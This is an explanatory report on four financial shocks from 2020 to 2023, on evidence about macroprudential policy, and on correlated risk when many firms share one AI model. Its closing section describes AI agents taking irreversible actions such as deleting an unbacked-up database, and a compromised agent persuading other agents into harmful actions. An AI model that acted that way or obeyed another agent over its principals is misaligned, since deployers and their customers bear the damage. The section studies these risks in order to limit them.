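Four shocks between March 2020 and March 2023 tested the authorities that governments had set up or strengthened after the financial crisis. In three of them, central banks had to buy bonds or lend on a large scale to stop the damage from spreading. Before each shock, somebody had seen part of the danger.

### March 2020: the rush for cash

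Just before the pandemic, nonbanks owned almost half of the world's financial assets, up from 42% in 2008, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). Many relied on being able to sell safe assets quickly, above all US government bonds (Treasuries). A seller usually needs a dealer, often part of a large bank, to buy the bonds and hold them until another buyer turns up. Some bond markets had grown much faster than the dealers' capacity to hold bonds. Investors who had no dealings with each other had a common exposure because they all relied on the same dealers.

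Some hedge funds also depended on these dealers for a strategy called the basis trade. Suppose a fund buys a Treasury bond for $100 and sells a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver the bond later at a fixed price. Together, the two trades will earn the fund $0.10 after costs. The fund borrows $98 of the purchase price through a repo, so it earns a 5% return on the $2 of its own money. But if the bond's price falls by $1 relative to the futures contract, the fund has lost half of that $2 on paper and must find cash for margin calls or sell the bond.

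Each regulator could see part of this. Confidential reports to American securities regulators showed that in mid-2019 the 25 largest hedge funds accounted for half of the industry's borrowing but held less than 14% of its net assets. Bank supervisors could see the dealers' balance sheets. But much of the repo lending between hedge funds and dealers went unreported, and many owners of Treasuries were foreign.

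In 2017 the Financial Stability Board had made recommendations about funds that borrow heavily and funds that promise quick withdrawals but own assets that are slow to sell. The Bank of England had also warned about these weaknesses. But Treasuries are normally among the easiest assets to sell, and their prices usually rise when investors are frightened.

Treasury prices rose at first. Then, around 11 March 2020, investors began selling almost everything to raise cash, and Treasuries fell along with shares. On 16 March American share prices dropped by 12%, the most in one day since 1987. Foreign holders sold almost $300 billion more in Treasuries than they bought that month, and hedge funds closed basis trades worth almost $90 billion. The two figures may overlap, since some hedge funds are based in the offshore centres where much of the foreign selling originated. Dealers could not or would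 not buy everything that investors were trying to sell. Prices swung more widely, which led to more margin calls and more sales.

Accounts differ on how much blame the hedge funds deserve. Idzelis (2020) reported in *Institutional Investor* that a Harvard researcher had concluded that the funds did not cause the turmoil. Based on the figures, the funds appear to have made a bad situation worse but not to have been the largest sellers.

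In March, investors also withdrew $125 billion, or 11% of assets, from prime money market funds, which make short-term loans to companies and banks. Funds open to any institutional investor lost about 30%. A safeguard introduced after 2008 may have made this worse. It allowed a fund to charge for withdrawals or suspend them if its liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. If a fund starts with 35% in liquid assets and uses them to pay departing investors, it reaches that threshold after they withdraw a little over 7% of the fund. An investor who sees the share at 32% therefore has a good reason to leave that day. No prime fund restricted withdrawals, but the possibility was enough to worry investors.

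Central banks responded on a larger scale than in 2008. G7 central banks expanded their assets by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman failed. The Federal Reserve bought Treasuries, supplied dollars to 14 foreign central banks, and lent to banks that bought assets from money market funds. It also promised to buy corporate bonds. The extra interest that companies had to pay on their bonds began to fall the day the Federal Reserve announced this, seven weeks before it bought any on the open market.

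Banks held up much better than in 2008. They had more capital and liquid assets, so lenders did not panic about which bank would fail next. Companies that could no longer sell short-term debt could draw on credit lines from their banks, and deposits at American banks grew by about $476 billion in March. But banks also had help from central banks, so the episode does not show how they would have coped without it. The Financial Stability Board attributed part of the growth in lending outside banks to the reforms that had made banks safer.

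In November 2020 the board warned that the weaknesses behind the turmoil were still there, and that firms might take less care if they expected central banks to step in again. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission abolished money market funds' power to block withdrawals at the 30% threshold and required the funds to hold more liquid assets. It also adopted a rule to move much of Treasury trading to central counterparties.

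### March 2021: one client, several banks

Archegos Capital Management was a family office that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies. In these swaps, a bank pays the client any gain on the shares, and the client pays the bank any loss. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, and the client deposits a fraction of their value as margin.

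The banks were all exposed to Archegos and to the same few shares. Suppose six banks each own 5 million shares in one company because of swaps with the same client, and the market can absorb 5 million shares in two days without much effect on the price. Each bank expects that it could sell its shares in two days if the client defaults. But together they would have 30 million shares to sell, and the client's margin might not cover the fall in price.

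A Bank of England speech, *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022), explained that no bank knew how large Archegos's total positions were. Archegos held these positions through swaps, so the banks owned the shares and Archegos did not appear in public records as a large shareholder. As a family office, it was also exempt from the reports that hedge fund managers file. The US Congress called in 2010 for rules on reporting such swaps to a central database, but the rules took effect only in November 2021.

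Banks had seen this problem in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after borrowing from many banks, none of which could see its total debts. Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, set limits on its exposure to Archegos, but Archegos frequently exceeded them and the bank's risk managers repeatedly failed to act, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Fortune* that senior managers did not know the size of the exposure until Archegos collapsed.

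Archegos's positions peaked at about $160 billion, according to American authorities. When several of the shares it had bet on fell in March 2021, it could not meet its margin calls and defaulted on 25 March. The banks' sales pushed prices down further. Some banks that sold early lost little. Breeden put the total loss at around $10 billion, of which Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and the Japanese bank Nomura nearly $3 billion.

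The authorities did not need to rescue anyone, because the banks had enough capital to bear the losses. Credit Suisse commissioned an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted more than 80 interviews in three months. British supervisors wrote to the heads of banks, requiring them to review their controls on such risks. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* reports that British and American supervisors were sharply critical of how Credit Suisse had run this business. They fined the bank in 2023.

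Breeden argued that banks should ask such clients about their total borrowing, just as a mortgage lender asks about a household's other debts. This would help when clients are honest, but in 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud after prosecutors argued that Archegos had lied to its banks about its positions. A supervisor that promptly received each bank's records could add up the positions without trusting the client.

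### September 2022: British pension funds

A traditional British pension scheme promises to pay its members set pensions for decades. When interest rates fall, the scheme needs more money today to cover those promises. Long-dated gilts protect it because they rise in value when rates fall. But many schemes were short of money and also wanted to own shares, which they hoped would earn more. LDI funds let them hold both by borrowing to buy gilts.

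Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the danger in a letter to Parliament (Cunliffe, 2022). In his simplified example, an LDI fund owns gilts worth 100 and has borrowed 50 to buy them, so its capital is 50. If gilts fall by 30%, it has assets of 70 and capital of 20. To bring its borrowing back down to half of its assets, it must either get 15 from the pension schemes or sell gilts worth 30. Many funds held the same gilts and had the same kind of borrowing, so they would have to do this at the same time.

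The pension schemes themselves may have been better off. Between the end of 2021 and September 2022, rising interest rates cut the value of British schemes' assets by 20% and the value of the pensions they owed by 36%. Most schemes therefore had good reason to support their LDI funds, but many could not get cash to them quickly enough.

Three regulators split supervision of this market. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, the Financial Conduct Authority the fund managers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority the banks that lent to the funds. Most of the funds were based outside Britain. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was responsible for monitoring the whole system, but the Bank did not directly regulate the schemes, the managers or the funds.

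The committee had looked into this kind of risk four years earlier. The Bank of England (2018) tested how 103 nonbanks, including the pension funds that used derivatives most, would cope with margin calls on interest rate derivatives if rates suddenly rose.

| Sudden rise in interest rates | Cash the firms would be short of |
|---|---|
| 0.25 percentage points | £0.16 billion |
| 0.5 percentage points | £0.43 billion |
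| 1 percentage point | £1.43 billion |

The largest shortfall was 9% of the margin calls, and the committee saw "no major systemic vulnerability" from margin calls on derivatives. It considered the test very conservative because one important British interest rate had not risen by one percentage point in a day or a week since at least 1990.

The Bank of England acknowledged that this test did not cover demands for more collateral on repos, although the same report showed that pension funds were the largest nonbank borrowers in the gilt repo market. The report also noted that supervisors lacked the data to measure the risks properly, and that it was unclear whether pension funds paid enough attention to their need for cash. In the table, a rise in rates four times as large produced a shortfall nine times as large, so a shock beyond 1 percentage point could have caused a much larger shortfall.

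That shock came after 23 September 2022, when the British government announced large tax cuts. By Monday evening, LDI managers had warned the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. On Tuesday evening, they reported that several funds would probably owe more than their assets were worth and would have to start closing down the next morning. The banks that had lent to those funds would then probably sell the gilts they held as collateral.

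The interest rate on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points over a few days, depending on which Bank of England figure is used. Cunliffe pointed out that the largest daily rise in data from 2000 until that week was 0.29 points, and that other tests had also stopped at 1 point. This is a fair defence of the 2018 test's designers, but it also shows the weakness of relying on past prices. Part of the rise came from LDI funds' own selling, and the effect of so many leveraged funds selling together could not be predicted from earlier data.

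Most of the urgent trouble was in pooled funds, which made up only 10–15% of the LDI market. Each fund served many small pension schemes, which usually had a week or two to supply more money, but the crisis developed too quickly for that.

On 28 September the Bank of England announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, at first up to £5 billion a day. The 30-year rate fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion over 13 days. LDI funds used the time to raise more than £40 billion, according to Breeden. She thought they had also sold more than £30 billion of gilts. Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil* cites a later figure of £23 billion from the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey.

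Afterwards, the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points (Bank of England, *Bank staff paper*, 2023). About 1.7 points covers a market-wide shock of a size expected once in a hundred years, and the other 0.8 allows a fund to keep operating while it raises more money. The committee had no power to impose this itself, so it asked the Pensions Regulator to act. Within a month the regulator published guidance, *Using leveraged liability-driven investment* (The Pensions Regulator, 2023).

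### March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

When interest rates were very low, many American banks bought long-dated bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that keeps the bond until it matures will get the full amount back, and accounting rules often let it leave the loss out of its capital in the meantime. If depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell the bond, the loss reduces its capital. At the end of 2022, American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their securities, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits.

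Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed because its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. This was public information, and the bank's 2022 accounts also showed losses of about $15 billion on bonds it meant to keep until they matured, almost as much as its capital of $16 billion.

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest rate risk, according to the *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. They issued no formal finding until November 2022, and the bank failed before they could lower its rating for this risk. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and it responded partly by changing the assumptions to ones that made the risk look smaller.

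Fortune (2023) reported that Silicon Valley Bank had never gone through an official stress test, because it had grown too recently to be included. A test might not have revealed the problem anyway. Except in 2013 and 2015, the Federal Reserve's scenarios almost always combined a recession with falling interest rates, according to Credit Union Times (2023). The American Bankers Association (2022) noted that by mid-2022, interest rates were already far above those in that year's test. Feldberg (2024), a former official at the Office of Financial Research, told Congress that he and his colleagues had called a decade earlier for tests with several scenarios.

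On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. The two sums together were more than four fifths of the bank's deposits. Californian regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Washington Mutual, still the largest American bank ever to fail, lost less than $20 billion in deposits over about two weeks in 2008.

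Two days later, New York regulators closed Signature Bank, and the federal government protected all depositors at both banks. The Federal Reserve offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds so they would not have to sell them at a loss. This dealt directly with the common exposure, but First Republic, which also had many uninsured deposits, still failed on 1 May.

Credit Suisse, by contrast, had lost its customers' confidence after years of scandals and losses, including those from the collapse of the investment firm Archegos. Customers withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022, and the American bank failures in March 2023 renewed the panic. The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse large sums, and on 19 March the government arranged its sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs. At the time, Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemic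 banks and still met its capital requirements.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, reviewed its own work on Credit Suisse in December 2023. It had inspected the bank on site 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action. FINMA concluded that it had reached the limits of its legal powers, and asked for the power to fine banks and to hold individual managers responsible. The inspections show that FINMA knew about the bank's weaknesses but could not get the bank to fix them in time.

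Examiners knew about the bank's weakness for more than two years before they issued a formal finding, and American officials still disagree about why. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed changes after 2018, when supervisors became less assertive and Congress relaxed the rules for all but the largest banks, but it accepted that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank. In September 2026 the ABA Banking Journal reported that Michelle Bowman, who leads the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, had cited an independent review that found these changes did not cause the delays.

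The Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios to its 2024 stress tests, some with higher interest rates. But higher rates usually increase what banks earn from lending (Publicnow, 2024). A test that counts this income but leaves out falling bond prices and deposit withdrawals could make a bank like Silicon Valley Bank look healthier.

### Why each crisis came as a surprise

Supervisors missed some risks because those risks lay outside the firms they oversaw. They knew about other risks but expected milder shocks. In some cases, supervisors or a bank's own staff saw the problem at a single firm but did too little about it. Most of the crises involved more than one of these failures.

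| Crisis | Outside the supervised perimeter | Known but judged too mild | Seen at one firm but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Hedge funds, foreign owners of Treasuries | Sudden withdrawals from funds | |
| Archegos | A family office exempt from reporting | | Broken limits at Credit Suisse |
| British pension funds | LDI funds based abroad | A 2018 test that stopped at 1 percentage point | |
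| Silicon Valley Bank | | Stress tests with falling interest rates | Weaknesses noted from 2020 |
| Credit Suisse | | | 382 points needing action |

Archegos is the clearest case of a risk outside the supervisors' remit, although the banks that financed it were all supervised. Those banks' records together contained its total exposure, but nobody had combined them. More data would have helped much less with the pension funds. The Bank of England had identified the right weakness in 2018, and a stress test that used a larger shock and included repos would probably have worried it more. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners and the published accounts had already revealed the danger, so supervisors needed neither new data nor a clever scenario to see it.

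In 2020, 2021 and 2022, the trouble started outside banks, and banks mostly absorbed losses or kept lending. This was an improvement on 2008, when banks' own losses were at the centre of the crisis. But banks failed again in 2023, when capital requirements did not stop the run on Credit Suisse, and rules that were strictest for the largest banks did not prevent a panic that started at a smaller one.

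Leveraged trading in government bonds is still a concern. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, shares and Treasuries again fell together for several days, and some hedge funds closed leveraged trades. The market kept working without emergency purchases by central banks. Later that year the Bank of England judged that risks to financial stability had increased during 2025, and its concerns included hedge funds' borrowing in the gilt repo market, according to City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability*. The authorities now know about the trades and have some data on them, but they could still underestimate how many funds would have to sell at once.

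## Has system-wide supervision worked, and what holds it back?

The crises since 2008 do not show whether the new supervision works, because nobody can count the ones it prevented. Researchers have mostly studied whether lending and house prices grow more slowly after an authority tightens its rules, which is easier to observe. Supervisors also want banks to survive when a boom ends, which these studies do not measure.

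### Effects on lending and house prices

Araujo, Patnam and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Macroprudential Policy*, collected 6,627 estimates from 58 studies for the IMF. Because the studies used different units, the team divided each estimate by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it usually varies. They then averaged comparable estimates, giving more weight to precise ones and correcting for researchers' tendency to publish striking results.

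In studies of whole countries, a typical tightening reduced credit by about 0.05 standard deviations within a year. Annual credit growth in such studies has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the effect is roughly 0.6 points, which would lower growth from 10% to 9.4%. The effect on house prices was weaker. Limits on mortgages relative to income or house value reduced borrowing but had no detectable effect on prices.

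These averages are rough. Most of the studies record only that an authority tightened a rule, so a slight change counts as much as a drastic one. Authorities also tend to tighten when credit is booming, which can hide the effect. Almost 80% of the country-level studies were too imprecise to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.05.

Some of the lending that banks give up also moves to lenders the rules do not cover, which economists call leakage. For example, a company that cannot borrow from its local bank may borrow from a foreign bank or an investment fund. Araujo and colleagues also estimated leakage, though from only 59 results. The table gives the average effects of tightening the rules, in standard deviations.

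| Rule tightened | Credit, in studies of individual banks or firms | Credit, in studies of whole countries | Cross-border and nonbank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing rules, such as mortgage limits | −0.19 | −0.04 | +0.005 |
| Liquidity and other rules | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Broad rules, such as capital requirements | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The columns measure different quantities, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough estimate of the net effect. But for capital requirements and other broad rules, leakage could offset much of the fall in bank lending. Leakage is tiny for housing rules, so it cannot explain why their effect is only a fifth as large in studies of whole countries as in more detailed studies. More likely, the detailed studies focus on the banks and borrowers that a rule constrains, while national figures also include everyone else.

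*House price booms and policy choices* (Fell, 2026), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), is a newer analysis of 81 studies, limited to housing credit and house prices. Fell found that a tightening reduced growth in housing credit by 0.037 standard deviations over a year and growth in house prices by 0.022. Both figures depend on how he corrected for publication bias. A simpler version of the calculation put the effect on credit at almost zero. Fell regards that result as a distortion caused by the bias, but the statisticians who developed both versions advise trusting the one he used only if the simpler one shows an effect. The average effect across all these tools may therefore be very small.

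Some tools reduce credit growth much more than the average. Fell looked separately at studies that estimated the effects of several tools at once, and found that limits on loan repayments relative to income reduced credit growth by 0.32 standard deviations, while limits on loans relative to house value reduced it by only 0.05. A limit based on income still restrains borrowing in a boom, whereas a limit based on house value lets people borrow more as prices rise.

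Capital requirements had weaker effects on housing credit, but Fell says their main purpose is to help banks absorb losses, which credit growth figures do not measure. In a conference talk for the ECB, he said researchers know more about how these policies moderate booms than about how much they add to resilience. A review published by SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, cites research that looked at bad outcomes directly and found that tighter policy made very low economic growth less likely.

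### What banks did with their buffers in 2020

The pandemic was the first worldwide test of whether banks would use their buffers to keep lending. International rules include a countercyclical buffer, which authorities can release, and a permanent buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank may draw on the permanent buffer, but it must then restrict dividends and bonuses.

Suppose a bank has capital of 11%, a minimum requirement of 8% and a permanent buffer of 2.5%. In principle, it can lose 3 percentage points before it breaks the minimum. But the restrictions start at 10.5%, and investors may take them as a sign of trouble. If the managers are determined to avoid this, they will start cutting loans after the bank has lost only half a point.

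In March 2020, authorities had little buffer capital to release. Funcas' *Scant use of capital buffers during the pandemic* (2021) notes that the countercyclical buffer was at or near zero when the crisis began. The Jacques Delors Centre (2021) concluded that most EU countries had built up too little buffer capital, and that banks were unwilling or unable to use what they had.

Banks as a group still kept lending, and according to the ECB (2021), those in the euro area met the demand for credit. But confidential American loan records show that banks with little room above their buffers cut lending commitments to small and medium-sized businesses by about 10% more than other banks did, after allowing for differences in demand. Banks seem to have treated the permanent buffer as part of the minimum.

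The test was not clean, because governments guaranteed many loans and central banks supported markets. The Basel Committee judged in 2021 that the buffer framework "has not yet been clearly tested", according to IFR, a financial news service. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, has cited Federal Reserve research on banks' reluctance as evidence that buffers did not work as intended. This is a good reason to make more of the existing capital releasable, as Britain has done, but a poor reason to require less capital, since the banks with the most room kept lending.

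### Would today's tools have prevented 2008?

In *Would Macroprudential Regulation Have Prevented the Last Crisis?*, Aikman, Bridges and colleagues (2019) worked out what an authority with modern tools would have had to do before 2008. By the end of 2010, American GDP per person was 8.5% below its earlier trend. They attributed about three quarters of the gap to fragile lenders and heavily indebted households, and estimated how far an authority could have reduced each of these weaknesses.

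For the lenders, they started from the roughly $200 billion that the Treasury invested in 15 large banks and securities firms during the crisis. These firms had about $8.4 trillion of risk-weighted assets. About three quarters of their lending was domestic, and an American countercyclical buffer applies only to that part. The buffer that would have raised the same capital in advance is therefore:

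$200 billion ÷ ($8,400 billion × 0.75) ≈ 3%

The buffer would have needed to be 4.7% to replace the Treasury's money and keep lending growing at its usual pace. The firms could have afforded this. Between 2005 and Lehman's failure, large American banks paid out $162 billion in dividends and spent $131 billion buying back their own shares. The authority would also have needed to make firms replace about $1.5 trillion of short-term borrowing with longer-term debt, roughly the amount the Federal Reserve later lent in emergency programmes.

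For households, Aikman and colleagues considered a ban on mortgages above four times the borrower's income. If everyone affected had borrowed the maximum instead, total mortgage debt in 2007 would have been only about 1% lower. Most of the benefit would have come from making lenders check incomes and test whether borrowers could still pay once a low introductory interest rate ended. Each check might have stopped more than $350 billion of risky loans, although some loans fall into both groups.

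Aikman and colleagues then asked whether real authorities could have done all this. In a 2018 presentation, they summed up their answer as "Maybe…". They thought America's Financial Stability Oversight Council would have made little difference, because it controls almost none of these tools. They thought Britain's Financial Policy Committee had a better chance, but it would have needed political support to bring more firms under the rules and would have had to use its powers aggressively.

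Even "maybe" could be too optimistic. The exercise gives the authority tools that governments designed with this crisis in mind. Officials at the Federal Reserve did discuss in 2005 whether houses were overvalued by up to 20%, but they mentioned "subprime" only 27 times in their policy meetings from 2000 to 2006, compared with 314 times in 2007. The 3% figure also rests on the assumption that it was the Treasury's investment that calmed the markets, although the government announced a guarantee of banks' new debt on the same day. Britain's neutral buffer, high by international standards, is only 2%.

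*A quantitative analysis of the countercyclical capital buffer* (Faria-e-Castro, 2021) has more optimistic results. In its model of the American economy, a buffer of about 2.5% greatly reduces the panic of 2008, and raising buffers while leverage is growing can make crises less than half as frequent. Authorities have seldom done this in practice. By June 2021, only 17 countries had ever set the buffer above zero, according to *Is a macroprudential reaction function emerging and is it sensible?* (Aikman, Bridges and colleagues, 2021).

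### Why authorities act late or not at all

A tighter rule has immediate drawbacks for people who notice them, such as a couple who are refused a mortgage. If the rule works, it prevents a crisis, but nobody can prove that the crisis would have happened. This gives officials an inaction bias, a tendency to put off tightening even when they suspect it is needed.

Crises are rare, which makes the bias worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic crisis once every 43 years. At that rate, an official who serves five years has about an 11% chance of facing one, but is almost certain to hear complaints about any rule that restricts lending. Waiting does not settle whether a suspected bubble is real. As Knight observed in 2006, if it does not burst, it may never have been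 a bubble, or the danger may still be growing.

Many of the new bodies lacked the power to act. Edge and Liang studied 58 countries and found that 41 had set up financial stability committees, which bring together several authorities. According to Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*, a summary of their work, only two committees could set policy directly, and 11 could tell another agency to act or explain why not. The finance ministry chaired or co-chaired the committee in 25 countries, more often than the central bank did. Edge and Liang concluded that governments had designed these committees more to share information than to act.

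A committee's powers appear to affect whether a country acts. Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that countries were more likely to raise the buffer if their committee had its own tools and a voting process. They were even more likely to do so if the committee or the finance ministry could set the buffer directly. Edge and Liang (2019) found that central banks with this power were not especially active, although international organisations often recommend putting them in charge. These are correlations, and a government that wants to restrain lending may also be more willing to create a strong committee. A committee that can only warn loses nothing by warning, so it has reason to warn about everything, and other agencies then have reason to ignore it.

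Banks also lobby against tighter rules, and their arguments become more persuasive as memories of the last crisis fade. *Nearly two decades after the global financial crisis, a new regulatory era* (Ekberg, 2026) describes a debate that has turned towards whether the post-crisis rules hold back growth and competitiveness. The Asset, a financial magazine, reports that Stephen Miran, who joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2025, has questioned the capital surcharge on global systemic banks. The concern about growth has some basis, as Araujo and colleagues found that tightening slightly reduces economic activity in the short run. But a study that follows the economy for only a year will usually capture this reduction without capturing the benefit of preventing a later crisis.

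Rules can also create common exposures. Before 2008, American rules gave ordinary mortgages a risk weight of 50% and triple-A mortgage securities a weight of 20%. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 if it swapped them for the securities. Every bank had the same reason to make the swap. A supervisor who sets one rule for all banks needs to check whether the rule is pushing them towards the same assets.

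### Foresight or resilience

Some critics think authorities should stop trying to spot the next crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann call it "almost axiomatic" that crises surprise the authorities, because an authority that saw one coming would have prevented it. They argue the financial system is so complex that a supervisor who investigated every warning sign would mostly find false alarms. Supervisors also tend to learn which data they needed only after a crisis begins, as with mortgage securities in 2008.

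Swiss supervisors knew about Credit Suisse's weaknesses for years but could not get the bank to fix them, so it goes too far to say that crises are surprises by definition. False alarms are still a real practical problem, which is a reason to make the system able to withstand shocks that nobody has predicted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that governments should first deal with undercapitalised banks and end the expectation of bailouts, and only then decide which macroprudential tools they still need.

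Defenders of these tools reply that a buffer does not require a forecast. Capital absorbs losses equally well on mortgages, company loans or government bonds. Aikman and colleagues themselves concluded that authorities should be humble about their ability to spot risks and build in some slack, perhaps by keeping the countercyclical buffer above zero in normal times. Starting above zero also makes it easier to act late. If an authority raises the buffer by half a point every six months, the buffer reaches 3% two and a half years after the first increase if it starts from zero, but only six months after if it starts from 2%.

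Both sides want banks to have more capital before anyone knows what will go wrong, but they disagree about how much a system-wide supervisor can add to that. The experience of 2020 favours the sceptics on banks. Most countercyclical buffers were at or near zero, so nearly all the capital that protected banks came from permanent requirements that applied whether or not supervisors had spotted a boom. One of these, the surcharge on systemic banks, does depend partly on a system-wide view, because regulators have to compare banks to set it.

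But extra capital at banks protects the system only from losses that fall on banks. It did not stop British pension funds from having to sell gilts in 2022, and the 2008 calculation would have failed if nobody had noticed that large securities firms were outside the ordinary capital rules. Supervisors need a wide view mainly to find where general resilience is missing. A wider view has helped most when someone could act on it at once, as in the 2009 American stress test, which the Treasury backed with a promise of capital.

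## How can many users of one AI model fail together?

Companies that build on the same AI model have a common exposure, like banks that own the same mortgages. Many companies do share a model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI systems, estimates that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A shared model can hurt its users together if the provider goes offline, the model makes the same mistake everywhere, an update changes every deployer's product at once, or AI systems react to one another.

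### What a single deployer can see

If several insurers use one model to read claim documents and it becomes unavailable, they may all pay claims late, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. Each insurer notices an outage immediately and can prepare for one. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests choosing a substitute from another provider in advance and measuring how much worse it performs. But an insurer does not know how many others have chosen the same substitute, which may be unable to serve them all at once. Switching software vendors may not help either, because both vendors may use the same underlying model.

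A shared error is harder to notice because the product keeps working. If the model misreads a clause that is common in flood policies, every insurer that relies on it may set aside too little money for claims. The losses will differ, since insurers have different customers and adapt the model in different ways. An insurer can have staff check a sample of documents and correct its own reserves, so *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that firms cannot mitigate such a shared dependency through their own controls. But the sample cannot show whether rivals have made the same mistake, which supports the paper's other claim, that firms cannot see the dependency from their own position. Switching models might not remove the error, since models developed separately may share weaknesses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

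An update can introduce an error everywhere on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a new version that starts inventing facts when asked a certain kind of question. A deployer that repeats its tests after each update will notice this only if the tests include that kind of question. An improvement can also cause trouble. If the new version correctly rates flood risk as higher, several insurers may cut their cover in the same week, and homeowners may be unable to get insurance. Each insurer may not know that the others are about to do the same.

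AI agents, which take actions such as placing orders or changing software, can also affect one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) model a market in which AI traders receive partly the same signal. Their trades move prices, and developers then retrain the AI models on those prices. In the model, the shared signal alone makes prices more volatile, but extreme losses grow only when combined with this feedback. Meng and Chen estimate that the combination increases such losses by roughly 18–54%. The estimate is imprecise partly because they infer the feedback from how slowly prices return to their underlying value. Even a firm that records everything its own agent does cannot tell how much of a price movement comes from other agents responding to the same signal.

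### A shared shock does not average out

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in their own names. Their second chapter covers a large group of agents that use one foundation model, and the same mathematics applies to deployers.

The harm to each deployer is the sum of a shared shock, such as a bad update, and a part of its own that is independent of everyone else's. As the number of deployers grows, the expected shortfall of their average harm, meaning the average over the worst cases, approaches

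*Mp*/(1 − *t*) + *m*

- *M* is the harm that the shared shock does to each deployer.
- *p* is the probability of the shock in a given period.
- *t* sets how bad a case must be to count. If *t* is 95%, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 5% of cases.
- *m* is the average of each deployer's independent harm.

Suppose *M* is 100, *p* is 1%, *t* is 95% and *m* is 2. The average harm is then 1% × 100 + 2 = 3. The shock occurs in a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, where harm is 102. Harm is 2 in the other four fifths, so the expected shortfall is 22. Without the shared shock, the expected shortfall would be 2, because good and bad luck would average out across deployers. Adding more deployers removes the risk from their independent problems but not the shared risk.

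The formula holds only if *p* is no more than 1 − *t*, so that all the shock cases fit into the worst 5%. If *p* were 10%, the shock would occur in all of the worst 5% of cases and the expected shortfall would be 102, but the formula would give 202.

Spreading deployers across several models helps, but expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases can hide the benefit. Suppose deployers divide equally among four models, each with an independent 1% chance of a shock. When one model fails, average harm is 27 instead of 102. But failures are almost four times as frequent and still fit into the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall remains 22. Over the worst 1% of cases, expected shortfall falls from 102 to about 28.

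Some actions cause irreversible harm, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring detects such an action only after it has happened, so better monitoring does not reduce the harm in their model. Removing the agents' ability to take the action does reduce it, as does exposing fewer agents to the shared shock.

### How a failure spreads between agents

A failure can also start with one agent and spread, for example through shared passwords or software. Let *b* be the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the failure. If *b* is below 1, the failure dies out after reaching a few agents. If *b* is above 1, it may spread to a large share *S* of them, where

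*S* = 1 − exp(−*bS*)

An agent escapes only if none of the affected agents passes the failure to it. In a large, randomly connected group, the chance of that is exp(−*bS*), where *S* is the share of agents affected. This must equal the share that escapes, 1 − *S*. If *b* is 1.5, a large outbreak affects about 58% of agents. The share affected rises sharply once *b* passes 1. Almost every agent escapes at 0.9, but a large outbreak reaches 31% of them at 1.2. When *b* is 1.5, a failure that starts with a random agent has a 58% chance of growing into a large outbreak.

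Separating the agents limits the damage. If a company divides them into four equal groups with no links between groups, and *b* is still 1.5 within each, a failure that starts with one agent reaches at most about 15% of the total. An attacker who breaks into all four groups can still reach 58%. Separation also doesn't protect against a fault in the shared model, because every group has that fault from the start.

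Agents are linked by messages as well as by passwords and software. A compromised agent may persuade another to take a harmful action that the second has permission to take. Suppose each affected agent passes the failure to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and persuades another 0.4. The total is 1.2, which is above 1, so the failure can spread widely, even though someone who checked only the technical links would conclude that it could not. This assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure in both ways. If it can only persuade others, the failure dies out in this example.

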